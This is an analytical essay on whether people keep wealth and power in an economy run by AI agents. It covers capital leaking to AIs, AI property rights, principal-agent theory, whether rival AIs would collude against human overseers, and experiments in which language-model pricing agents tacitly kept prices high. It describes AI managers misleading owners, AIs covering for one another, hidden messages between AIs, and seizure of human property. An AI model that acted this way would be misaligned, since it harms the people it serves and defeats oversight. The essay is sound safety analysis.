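Millidge compares people entering the AI economy to aristocrats entering the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the land, controlled politics, and could afford the huge investments that industry needed. Yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in some countries. One reason was that land stopped being the most valuable kind of capital. Factories earned far more than land, and people who started with one factory could reinvest the profits until they were richer than the aristocrats.

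Millidge doubts that it would have been enough for an aristocrat to buy a small share of everything, as modern financial advice might suggest. Index funds hold established companies, while much of the growth in a revolution comes from new ones, many of which grow so profitably that they hardly need outside investors.

Owners also lose out when they don't know what their property is worth to somebody else. Suppose a field earns £10 a year from wheat but would earn £100 as the site of a cotton mill. A landlord who understands only wheat might gladly rent it out for £20, and the mill owner would keep the other £80. Millidge thinks AIs that could own property would gain in the same way, because they would understand the new industries better than the people whose capital they used, and that they would invest what they gained.

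Even if only 1% of the gains leaked to AIs this way, Millidge argues, people's share would shrink again and again. Suppose people start with everything, AIs receive a fixed fraction of the returns on people's capital, and everyone reinvests at the same rate of return. Then:

*people's share = (size of the economy ÷ starting size)^(−fraction leaked)*

| Returns that leak to AIs | People's share after 10-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth | After million-fold growth |
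|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |

Millidge is right that a leak would shrink people's share, but a 1% leak would hardly matter for a very long time. A 50% leak would be a disaster, and Millidge thinks established owners have usually kept less than half of the value created in periods of rapid change. However, the newcomers who took the rest, such as mill owners who overtook dukes, were also people, so humanity's share stayed at 100%.

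Wealth can pass to AIs only if they can keep what they earn, either because the law allows it or because nobody stops them. Millidge admits that firms have little direct reason to build AIs that work for themselves, and expects such AIs to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that people would probably keep most capital if aligned AIs were as capable as unaligned ones. The commenter's comparison was that the aristocrats would have done much better if they had owned 90% of the capital and 90% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. This is the strongest point against Millidge, and it makes the security of ownership depend on alignment, as Christiano's reply to Critch did.

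Other commenters disputed whether the aristocrats did badly. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. Millidge grants that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did centuries ago. He expects people's lives to improve too, while their share of the economy falls towards zero.

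### Owning what you don't understand

Millidge's last argument applies even if AIs never own anything. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a tiny stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. Shareholders can usually prevent the worst abuses but not much else. AI managers would widen this gap in knowledge, especially in industries that were new to shareholders. People could therefore lose control of companies years before they lost legal ownership.

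A critic who commented on *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that this ignorance harms owners much. The critic pointed out that most shareholders have no idea how their companies work, yet companies mostly benefit their shareholders, and people are glad to buy the shares. That is true, but their ignorance does them little harm because other people have reasons to check on the companies. Auditors check the accounts, and investors who bet on a share price falling make money by exposing fraud. If AIs take over that work too, owners are safe only if those AIs report honestly.

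Dividends are harder to fake than reports because they must be paid in money the owner can spend. An owner who keeps receiving them knows that the company is making or borrowing money. But a manager could pay them for decades while moving the most valuable assets out of the owner's reach.

What people own also matters if AIs bid up the price of energy. Suppose a household spends $5,000 a year on energy and receives $5,000 a year in dividends from a power company. If the price of energy and the dividends both rise tenfold, the household can still pay its energy bill. A household that uses the same amount of energy but receives $5,000 a year in fixed bond interest could pay for only about five weeks of it.

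Millidge thinks the danger depends on how fiercely AIs compete and how much their needs overlap with people's, since AIs might find it easier to expand elsewhere than to fight over what people use. According to Trammell and Patel, owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income for them, and there are few signs of this share rising. They presume it would rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world, so people might have a long time to buy land and energy before they needed to own them.

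### Why the strong might leave the weak their property

All this assumes that AIs don't take what people own. A single AI stronger than everyone else combined could do so, but it would be harder if there were many AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom someone else tries to dominate. To rob a minority safely, a conspirator has to persuade most of the powerful to switch sides at about the same time, and any of them might report the plan.

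AIs that conspired to seize people's property would also risk losing their own later, because they would belong to a smaller group that had just shown it was willing to plunder its weakest members. Suppose people own 10% of all wealth and ten equally rich groups of AIs own 9% each. If the AIs seize people's property and share it equally, each group's share rises to 10%. But if the seizure creates more than a one in ten chance that a group will later lose everything, that group is better off leaving people alone. If people own only 1%, a chance above one in 100 is enough to deter it. In this respect, people's property becomes safer as their share shrinks, because the AIs gain less by taking it.

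This reasoning holds even if AIs don't care about people, but they must believe that they could be robbed next. They might not believe this if the distinction between people and AIs is so obvious that robbing people looks like an exception. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore warns against having separate laws for people and AIs, and suggests that a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures would be safer because it would make the distinction less clear.

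Guive Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaskans own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and could easily win a war over it, but they leave it alone, mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

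In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans, and that AIs could adopt a rule of taking property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AIs will also become obsolete as better ones replace them, so an AI that expects to live on its savings one day should not want such a rule.

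Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins an economy is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the Bolsheviks did this during a civil war, and they took property from people who were using it to produce things. After the Second World War, Japan and Taiwan made landlords sell much of their land cheaply to the tenants who farmed it, and both economies then grew fast. People who live off property that AIs run would be more like those landlords than like Russian farmers.

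Assadi's argument is also mostly about total expropriation. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could get the rest through partly coerced sales. Assadi thinks this plan made economic sense, but does not claim that it was just. Andrew Jackson instead drove out the Cherokees, who had signed treaties, which led other tribes to distrust the government and made later wars worse. That is a good reason for AIs not to behave like Jackson, but an AI that followed Jefferson's approach could still take nine-tenths of people's property.

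Filan suggested that if one AI seized human property, others could follow. If each of 200 AIs independently has a 0.5% chance of seizing some, the chance that at least one will do it is 63%. The others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the whole system.

History gives Assadi some support. Britain left many Indian princes their lands, while British settlers in Tasmania took everything from people who were far behind them technologically and shared no legal system with them. Assadi concluded that people are safest if AIs join the existing economy gradually, before the gap between AIs and humans becomes enormous. Even with property rights for AIs, he put the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5% to 10%, much of it from one AI, or one closely coordinated group, suddenly overtaking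 everyone else. Without those rights, he thought the risk might be twice as high.

### Letting AIs own property

AIs that own nothing would lose nothing if property rights broke down. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They intend these rights to protect people, whether or not AIs can suffer. *Consider granting AIs freedom* also argues that AIs with legal ways to pursue their goals would have less reason to rebel or steal.

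Salib and Goldstein start from a game in which people and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attacker gets 5,000 points if the other side is peaceful, and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1,000.

A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Small contracts could help, because each side would risk little if the other cheated. For example, people might give an AI some computing power in exchange for a cancer drug. If each such trade is worth 3 points to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

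Salib and Goldstein leave out that rewards now are usually worth more than rewards later, and say that including this would only mean more trades. That is true only for very patient traders. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, trading forever is worth only 3,000 points in total, which is less than attacking is worth. Bigger gains from each trade would solve this. Even then, either side would do better to attack if it expected the other to attack, so both also need a reason to trust that peace will hold.

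Some evidence from people suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies always had something to offer one another.

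Salib and Goldstein say that if people have nothing to offer, attacking becomes the AI's best strategy again. The AI might buy land or other resources from people, but only until it has what it wants. After that, peace depends on whether AIs still want human work, and bargaining may leave people with very little. Assadi's version doesn't have this limit, since it relies on AIs' dealings with one another.

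Under both proposals, the leak Millidge describes would become legal if AIs could keep their wages. Assadi expects AIs to earn more than people, invest the money and eventually own most property, and thinks this will happen almost regardless of what people do. Giving AIs rights might therefore reduce the risk that people lose power violently, but speed up a peaceful loss of power.

### Companies run by AIs for human owners

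*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could hold assets, sign contracts and face lawsuits like any other company. AIs would run it, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners.

The proposal addresses the problem that AIs can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so a victim may not be able to tell which AI caused the harm or who was responsible for it. An A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would not recognise any action taken on its behalf without one. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent belonged to an A-corp, a supplier that the agent cheated could trace the order to the A-corp's owners and sue the A-corp for its assets. The AI in charge could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $500.

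Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to look after an A-corp's assets because AIs need money and computing power, whatever their goals. A fine would therefore deter them even if they did not care about the law. A-corps whose AIs pursued conflicting goals would waste money and go out of business, while those with coherent goals would survive.

In theory, this closes Millidge's leak, since everything an A-corp earns belongs to people. But Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to pursue the goals of the AIs that manage them, which may differ from the owners' goals. An AI manager could reinvest all the earnings in its own projects and tell the owners that paying dividends would be unwise. A-corps would usefully make AIs easier to sue and fine, but owners would still have to judge whether their managers were serving them.

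### A few people in charge, or nobody

A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that people as a whole were less likely to lose power gradually than for a few people to end up with it or for plainly misaligned AIs to take it. The critic argued that owners can see what their AIs are doing and change it if the AIs mostly tell the truth, the AIs have no strong property rights until people are confident of their values, and there is no world war. Somebody would get rich from such an economy, and the critic could not see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power.

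One of the paper's authors replied that competition would push owners to hand decisions to AIs even if the AIs had no formal rights. This explains how owners could lose control of the market better than how they could lose their money. A small number of people already own most stocks, so the critic's prediction of concentrated power seems more likely if AIs obey their owners.

A few rich owners could at least help everyone else cheaply. If the economy grew 100-fold, they could match all of today's output by giving away 1% of theirs. They would also be less likely than machines to want what ordinary people need. Trammell and Patel expect "quadrillionaires" to bid for the world's most beautiful beach and ignore the roughly one million family houses around Kansas City, whereas an AI company might want the land for solar panels.

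But the owners would not have to help everyone else. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI that replaces labour would also make those already in power more effective and harder to remove. Owners who no longer needed workers or soldiers could be generous for 50 years and then stop. They could also harm people deliberately, which a market can't do. People in poorer countries would be especially exposed, because the owners might live abroad, where these people could not vote and their governments could not collect taxes.

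If nobody were in charge, there would be no owner to persuade, tax or overthrow. If plainly misaligned AIs took over, large shareholders would be no safer than people who own no shares. The richest people therefore have a selfish reason to support safeguards against both outcomes, but not against the one in which they keep power.

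## Whether rival AIs would restrain one another or join forces

If AIs take over the work of auditors and courts, people are safe only if the AIs doing the checking have reasons not to side with the AIs they check. Competition might give them those reasons, since one firm's AI usually gains little by covering up for another's.

### How rivalry could protect people

The simplest protection is that customers can switch to a competitor. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent favours certain suppliers, which costs the firm $50,000 a year. A competing agent would waste only $10,000 a year, and switching costs $15,000, so the firm would recover that cost in under five months. The seller of the first agent therefore risks losing the customer if its agent wastes much more than competing agents do. But the firm has to notice the waste, and switching won't help if every agent on the market wastes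 $50,000.

Rivals can help the wholesaler notice its agent's bad orders. The company that sells the better agent has a good reason to offer the wholesaler a free check of its past orders, because every bad order it finds is an argument for switching.

Having many AIs also makes a single failure less likely to be final. If one AI with bad goals controlled everything, people would not get a second chance. Millidge argues that with many AIs of roughly equal power, people could learn from the first bad one and do better with the next. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right the first time failure would be fatal, but expects them to learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures before then. He also points out, however, that companies can probably build valuable products without solving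 alignment, so nothing forces them to learn from those failures.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, worked out when competition among advisers would get people good advice even if no adviser's goals matched theirs. They imagine a doctor who consults several AIs, each made by a different drug company. Every AI prefers better treatments, but also prefers its own company's drugs. These biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' goals matches the doctor's.

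Now suppose the doctor is getting worse advice than an honest AI would give. Honest advice would raise the average of the AIs' scores, so at least one AI would gain by offering it, and the doctor would switch to that one. The market settles only when no AI can gain in this way. In general:

*user's benefit ≥ benefit from a perfectly aligned AI − 2 × mismatch*

The mismatch is the largest gap between the user's goals and the closest weighted average of the AIs' goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the mismatch is 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1 by relying on competing, biased AIs instead of a perfectly aligned one.

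Collina and colleagues tested how closely a weighted average can match what people want by giving a language model 100 versions of the same instructions for rating films. The best weighted average predicted people's actual ratings with about 71% less squared error than the best single version. In simulated markets with up to six AIs, most of which used invented preferences, adding a second AI usually helped the user a lot. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to users who want different things, provided that companies can tailor their AIs to each user and a similar condition holds across all users and companies.

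The biases don't cancel out if all the AIs lean the same way. When a patient needs rest and no drugs, every company's AI would still prefer to sell a drug. Control over AI may be similar, because AIs with very different goals could all prefer that people be unable to switch them off. The proof also assumes that each AI decides alone whether to change its advice, so it doesn't rule out the AIs coordinating. And the user must be able to tell which AI is most useful, an ability people lose in Christiano's story about factories and investments.

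### Clever agents and the people they serve

Robin Hanson thinks people could manage very capable AIs much as they manage clever employees. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to an earlier story by Christiano, in which AI systems become extremely good at whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, and people gradually lose control of where society is going. Hanson treats this as a question about agents who serve principals, which economists have studied for decades. An agent who knows or does things the principal can't see may earn more than it would take to hire someone for the job, and economists call the extra an *agency rent*.

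Hanson finds it plausible that losses to unfaithful agents grow in proportion to the work done. So if AIs let people do twice as much, people would lose about twice as much but still be better off. They would end up worse off only if the losses grew much faster than the gains.

According to Hanson, economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results depend heavily on luck, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can coordinate. They haven't found that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet the agents in them earn only modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would be better off with less capable ministers.

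Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the principal-agent literature for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The great majority of the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, and most assume that courts will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson suggest that rulers killed by their own guards may be a closer comparison. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483. His uncle became his protector and took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. Henry III, however, became king at nine and reigned for 56 years, and the difference was hardly that Edward's protector was cleverer than Henry's regents.

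Hanson replied that one can criticize the assumptions of any theory, and that people who think AI is radically different should have to show it. His reply is fair about the size of rents, but a model that assumes contracts are enforceable can't show that people will still be able to enforce them.

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his story didn't need unusually large rents. AIs could save ordinary ones until they had more influence than people, much like the leak Millidge describes. Carlier and Davidson think competition might keep rents small, because AIs are so easy to copy. Hanson's case therefore depends on AIs remaining rivals, since principals are safer when their agents are replaceable and can't coordinate. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the same difficulties arise when one AI delegates to another, so people may depend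 on AIs that struggle to supervise their own agents.

### Containing one dangerous AI

The arguments above concern the typical agent. A commenter on *And the AI would have got away with it too*, Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, objected that Christiano's real concern was whether at least one AI would be dangerous. If one agent in 1,000 would seize power given the chance, the typical agent is safe to hire, but an economy with a million agents contains 1,000 dangerous ones.

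Millidge thinks the outcome then depends on the balance between attack and defence. Every human society has some violent criminals, but they rarely bring it down because most people cooperate against them. Enough well-behaved AIs could contain a dangerous one in the same way if defending is not much harder than attacking. If attacking is much easier, one AI could do immense damage before the others stopped it.

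If defenders stop 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 300 attacks succeeds is about 95%. A bank can repay a customer whose account is emptied and fix the fault, but stopping 99% of attacks may be far from enough when a successful attack releases an engineered disease. So people could be quite safe from AI fraud while remaining exposed to AI-designed weapons.

Using AIs for defence could also concentrate power. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* points out that an AI guarding a home can't just wait for an attack, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To protect the home reliably, it would have to monitor and control a large part of the outside world. An AI that could do this for everybody would be close to a singleton, and people would then need protection from that AI.

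Rivals might at least stop any one AI from becoming that powerful. Millidge compares them to players of strategy games, who tend to combine against whoever is winning. If the strongest AI holds 30% of all power and seven others hold 10% each, it can beat any one of them but not four together. Such coalitions would preserve a multipolar world, but they would preserve people's place in it only if some members wanted to or if people had something to contribute to the coalition.

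### Why collusion is hard to keep up

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, has long argued that people could use very capable AIs without trusting any of them. He recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Under his scheme, some AIs would propose plans, others would look for flaws, people would choose, and further AIs would carry out the work or check on it. This works only if the critics don't secretly help the proposers, so Drexler lists the conditions that make such collusion easier or harder.

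| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of AIs** | Few | Many |
| **AIs that refuse to join** | The plan works without them | One refusal ruins it |
| **History and goals** | Similar | Different or opposed |
| **Communication** | Any AI can contact any other | Only through a few narrow channels |
| **Contact** | Repeated, with visible actions | A single decision, mostly hidden |
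| **Knowledge of the situation** | Shared by all | Different for each |

Drexler thinks engineers have practical reasons to choose designs that make collusion harder, even apart from preventing collusion. Using different models to propose ideas produces better ones, and using different models as critics catches more mistakes. A model that starts each task afresh gives more consistent results and has no memory of past dealings with other AIs. Drexler concludes that people can prevent collusion by design, which is a narrower claim than saying that AIs will not collude.

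A market is much less controlled. Purchasing agents deal with the same suppliers every week, communicate over the internet and can see one another's prices, so at least two entries in the left-hand column apply to them. A million copies of one model may also count as one conspirator, because they have the same history and probably very similar goals. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their few smartest AIs, there are "basically 10 minds" making almost all the decisions.

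*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that it is unnatural to expect AIs to cooperate with people but not with one another, especially when developers train them to coordinate on coding projects too large for any single agent. An AI trained to help other AIs may not be very suspicious when auditing them.

### The cookie thieves

Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* uses a small game to show how easily a plan to keep AIs apart can fail. Two AIs each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other AI steps in, the theft fails, the thief loses 2 points, and the AI that stepped in gets 1. It seems that neither AI would ever steal.

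But suppose each AI leaves the other alone until the other interferes. Each then earns 1 point a day. An AI that breaks the truce earns 2 points that day, one for its own cookie and one for stopping the other's theft, but nothing afterwards, because neither risks stealing again. Keeping the truce therefore earns more points on average if, on each day, the chance of another day is above 50%.

Letting the AIs meet only once removes this reason to cooperate, but that may not be enough to stop them from cooperating. They might be able to make binding promises, or predict each other's reasoning so well that each knows the other will reciprocate. Christiano discusses several such possibilities and isn't sure the list is complete.

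Christiano nevertheless doubts that collusion is inevitable, because AIs learn what their training rewards. In standard training, an AI that guards cookies scores worse whenever it lets another AI steal them. It would have scored better by stepping in in the same situation, so training pushes it to do that, even if both AIs would be better off with a truce.

This is a good argument about AIs trained on individual actions, but it is weaker for an agent scored on its company's year-end profit. A truce with a competitor can raise that profit, so training may reward the truce. In experiments, AI sellers have already learned to keep prices high.

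### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks schemes like Drexler's would fail against sufficiently capable AIs, because AIs that can do better by cooperating than by betraying one another will look for a way to cooperate, and may find one the designers missed. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a few children who govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reveals a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

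Yudkowsky and Soares consider it especially risky to have misaligned AIs help with alignment research. If the research succeeds, people get a superintelligence that serves them, and the misaligned AIs permanently lose their chance at power. The AIs would therefore have the strongest reason to collude just as the work neared completion. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs can already send one another hidden messages, even when developers trained them separately.

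AIs might also be able to make deals that people can't join. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that AIs could inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or jointly build a new AI that both trust to represent them. People couldn't take part safely, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trap.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to respect one another's property but not people's. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't think the farmer is a thief. If AIs saw people the way people see hens, an AI could rob people without damaging its reputation with other AIs. Assadi's argument that AIs would spare people's property for fear of losing their own would then fail.

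*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) doubts that AIs could merge their goals so neatly. An AI may not have a precise formula for its values to combine with another's, and the code it shows to others may not be the code it runs. The AIs would then need guarantees and enforcement, much as people do, which take time to build.

The disagreement is partly about timing. The children lose because the sociopaths can overpower them, and no system of rewards could have changed that for long. While people can still shut an AI down and give its work to a competitor, Drexler's methods could get useful work out of AIs that nobody trusts, including work on better safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares don't show that collusion is certain during that period, and Drexler doesn't show that people could maintain the necessary conditions across a whole economy.

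### What it takes to buy an informer

A simple example shows what both sides are relying on. Suppose several AIs can secretly take $100 million from people and split it equally. Any one of them can report the plan first. If people believe the report, they stop the theft and pay the informer a reward. If they don't, the theft goes ahead and the informer gets nothing. An AI that cares only about its own gain will report when:

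*reward × chance that people believe it > amount taken ÷ number of AIs*

| Number of AIs | Each one's share | Reward needed if people believe 50% of reports | Reward needed if people believe 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| 20 | $5 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| 100 | $1 million | $2 million | $10 million |

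The more AIs join a conspiracy, the smaller the reward needed to get one to betray the others, because each has less to lose by doing so. A larger group is also more likely to include an AI that exposes the plan without being offered a reward. If each AI has a 5% chance of reporting the plan for reasons of its own, and people believe half of such reports, a plan with five AIs survives 88% of the time, one with 20 survives 60%, and one with 100 survives 8%. But if the 100 AIs are copies of five models, and copies always make the same choice, the plan survives 88% of the time, as it would with five AIs.

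The reward needed to get one AI to report the others rises a great deal when the AIs expect to deal with each other repeatedly. If five AIs expect to take $100 million every year for ten years, each one's share is worth $200 million, and the reward has to exceed $400 million when people believe half of the reports. Distrust among the AIs lowers the required reward. For a single theft by five AIs, it falls from $40 million to $20 million if each sees only a 50% chance that the others will hand over its share. The AIs could remove that distrust by inspecting one another's minds, which would raise the required reward again.

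The treasure chest is a separate problem. If AIs that succeed can also seize the money set aside for informers, a bigger reward makes the theft more attractive too. The formula becomes:

*reward needed = amount taken ÷ (number of AIs × chance that people believe a report − 1)*

With five AIs and a 50% chance, the reward needed rises from $40 million to about $67 million. With five AIs and a 10% chance, no reward is large enough, because each extra dollar adds 20 cents to an AI's share of the loot but only 10 cents to what it can expect from reporting.

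People should put at least as much effort into checking reports of plots as into funding rewards, because AIs would invent plots if people just believed more reports. If people believe 10% of false reports, a $40 million reward makes an invented plot worth $4 million on average, unless there is a penalty for lying. Good checks make true reports more credible and false ones less so, but checking gets harder as the AIs involved become more capable than the people who judge them. Mohseni's advice to choose monitors from outside the population they watch would also help.

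The example also assumes that people can offer something comparable to what the AIs could take. If the AIs could take permanent control of the world's resources, even a small share may be worth more than any reward people could offer, at least to an AI with insatiable goals. An AI with limited goals might prefer a guaranteed reward to a risky attempt to gain a share of everything.

### When rivalry serves people

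Relations among AIs could take three forms, and the number of AIs doesn't by itself determine which one occurs. In the best case, AIs compete to serve people and expose one another's failures. This requires that people still have money, votes or legal authority that AIs or their owners want, and that they can recognise better service and switch to it. The AIs' faults must also differ enough that one AI gains by correcting another's, and no AI can be powerful enough to do irreparable damage before the others respond. Most of these conditions hold for AI products today, although customers may find it hard to judge an agent's work.

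### When people are bystanders

AIs can stay bitter rivals without benefiting people if they compete for something other than human customers, such as energy, territory or military advantage. The followers of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro captured the Inca capital in 1533 and within five years were fighting a civil war over who would control it, but the Inca did not regain their empire.

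Adding more rival AIs can increase the harm to people. In a standard economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals together spend 50% of what the prize is worth, while ten spend 90%. If AIs compete by using up land and energy that people need, the race may harm people whoever wins. A conflict can do the same damage faster, for example if AI-run companies or armies attack one another's power grids.

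None of this requires any AI to want to hurt people. It is enough that AIs need the same resources as people, that rivals gain by attacking or racing, and that nobody can hold them accountable for harm to outsiders. Obedient AIs could produce the same outcome if their owners were the rivals.

### When AIs ally against people

To form an alliance, AIs would need to have something they could take from people and share, and to trust one another to share it. An alliance is most likely among a few distinct AIs that deal with one another often, communicate privately and can verify promises. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* illustrates such an alliance with a tribal leader who tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The nations are competitors, but they understand each other better than either understands the tribe, so they see through the scheme and conspire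 to exploit the tribe.

An alliance of AIs against people would need only enough members to defeat the other AIs. If some powerful AIs care about people or reliably obey them, the world might instead divide into two camps, one of which would represent people's interests. People would then be much safer than if they faced all the AIs alone, though the conflict between the camps could still harm them.

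Precautions against one of these outcomes can make another more likely. More independent AIs would make a conspiracy harder to keep secret but add competitors to a race for energy. If people prevent AIs from communicating, the AIs will find it harder to plot, but also harder to agree on a ceasefire or a limit on how much water each may pump. Letting them make agreements that people can read and enforce would avoid some of this conflict, as long as people can understand the agreements.

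## What experiments with competing AI agents have found

Researchers cannot yet observe an economy run by AI agents, so they have put agents into small simulated markets to see whether the agents compete, collude or trade. Most of these experiments concern prices. Economists can calculate what competing sellers and a monopoly would each charge, so they can tell how far the agents' prices favour sellers over buyers. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI already sets some of its domestic fares, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

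### How AI sellers keep prices high

Several of the experiments build on one by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes it and repeats it with a newer model. In the original, two firms sell similar products, and each lets a copy of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, choose its price in each of 300 rounds. After every round, each agent learns both prices and its own sales and profit. It can look back over 100 rounds and read notes it wrote for itself in the previous round. The agents can't send each other messages. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit and don't mention collusion.

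Each unit costs $1 to make. If both sellers charge $1.47, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopoly that owned both firms would charge about $1.93. The experiment's demand formula gives these results for one round:

| Price at both firms | Units sold in total | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 94 | $22 |
| $1.93 (monopoly) | 73 | $34 |

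At the monopoly price, sellers earn about 50% more, while buyers pay 31% more per unit and buy 23% less.

Fish and co-authors tested two versions of the agents' instructions in 21 runs each. One told the agents to explore different strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive prices and reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and many of its runs came close to monopoly profits. The agents in those runs knew that a lower price would sell more, but they also wrote more often about avoiding a price war. When the researchers restarted some runs from an earlier point and added a concern about price wars to an agent's notes, its price rose.

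Garra found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level. A business owner could therefore raise prices by including a harmless-looking sentence about protecting profits in the instructions, without wanting a cartel or knowing that one had formed.

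In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4 agents acting as firms chose how much to produce, as oil producers do, and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The price rose when total output fell. In nine runs with two firms, the average price ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level, and at times the price was more than double that level. The abstract gives the peak as 200% above the competitive level, which would be triple, but the results show a peak of about double. Output sometimes fell to half of what competing firms would produce.

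Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents weren't simply bad at the game. Against a program that always produced the competitive amount, GPT-4 found its most profitable output in all three runs. Its investment was also close to the best level throughout. If both agents had at any point started maximising only the current round's profit, they would have reached competitive output in about three rounds.

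With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four largest firms produced less than they would have under competition, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more. It sometimes earned more than twice its competitive profit, because the others' lower output kept the price up. All the firms gained at the buyers' expense, but the smallest gained the most in proportion to its size.

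### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested how well such collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and set prices over many rounds. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
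| One patient agent and one that looks only at the short term | 10% |
| One agent with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A seller that cares only about the short term has more to gain from undercutting. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when the rival has undercut it, so it can't threaten to respond. The older algorithm disrupted collusion because it didn't detect the language model's attempts to signal a higher price. When a large model was paired with a small one, however, the large one set a high price and the small one followed. They took longer to settle than two equal agents did.

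These results support some of the conditions on Drexler's list, such as large numbers and unequal knowledge, but they don't support a simple rule that more sellers are better for buyers. Three agents reached higher prices than two, and five was the only number of agents at which lasting collusion did not appear before the experiment ended. Using different models may not prevent collusion either. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional AI* that, in a market with two products, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

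The information an agent sees may matter more than the model it runs on. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. Some language model agents saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. Others saw a summary of their own results and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices and how often to use each. Pairs of the first kind kept prices high, while pairs of the second kind ended near the competitive price.

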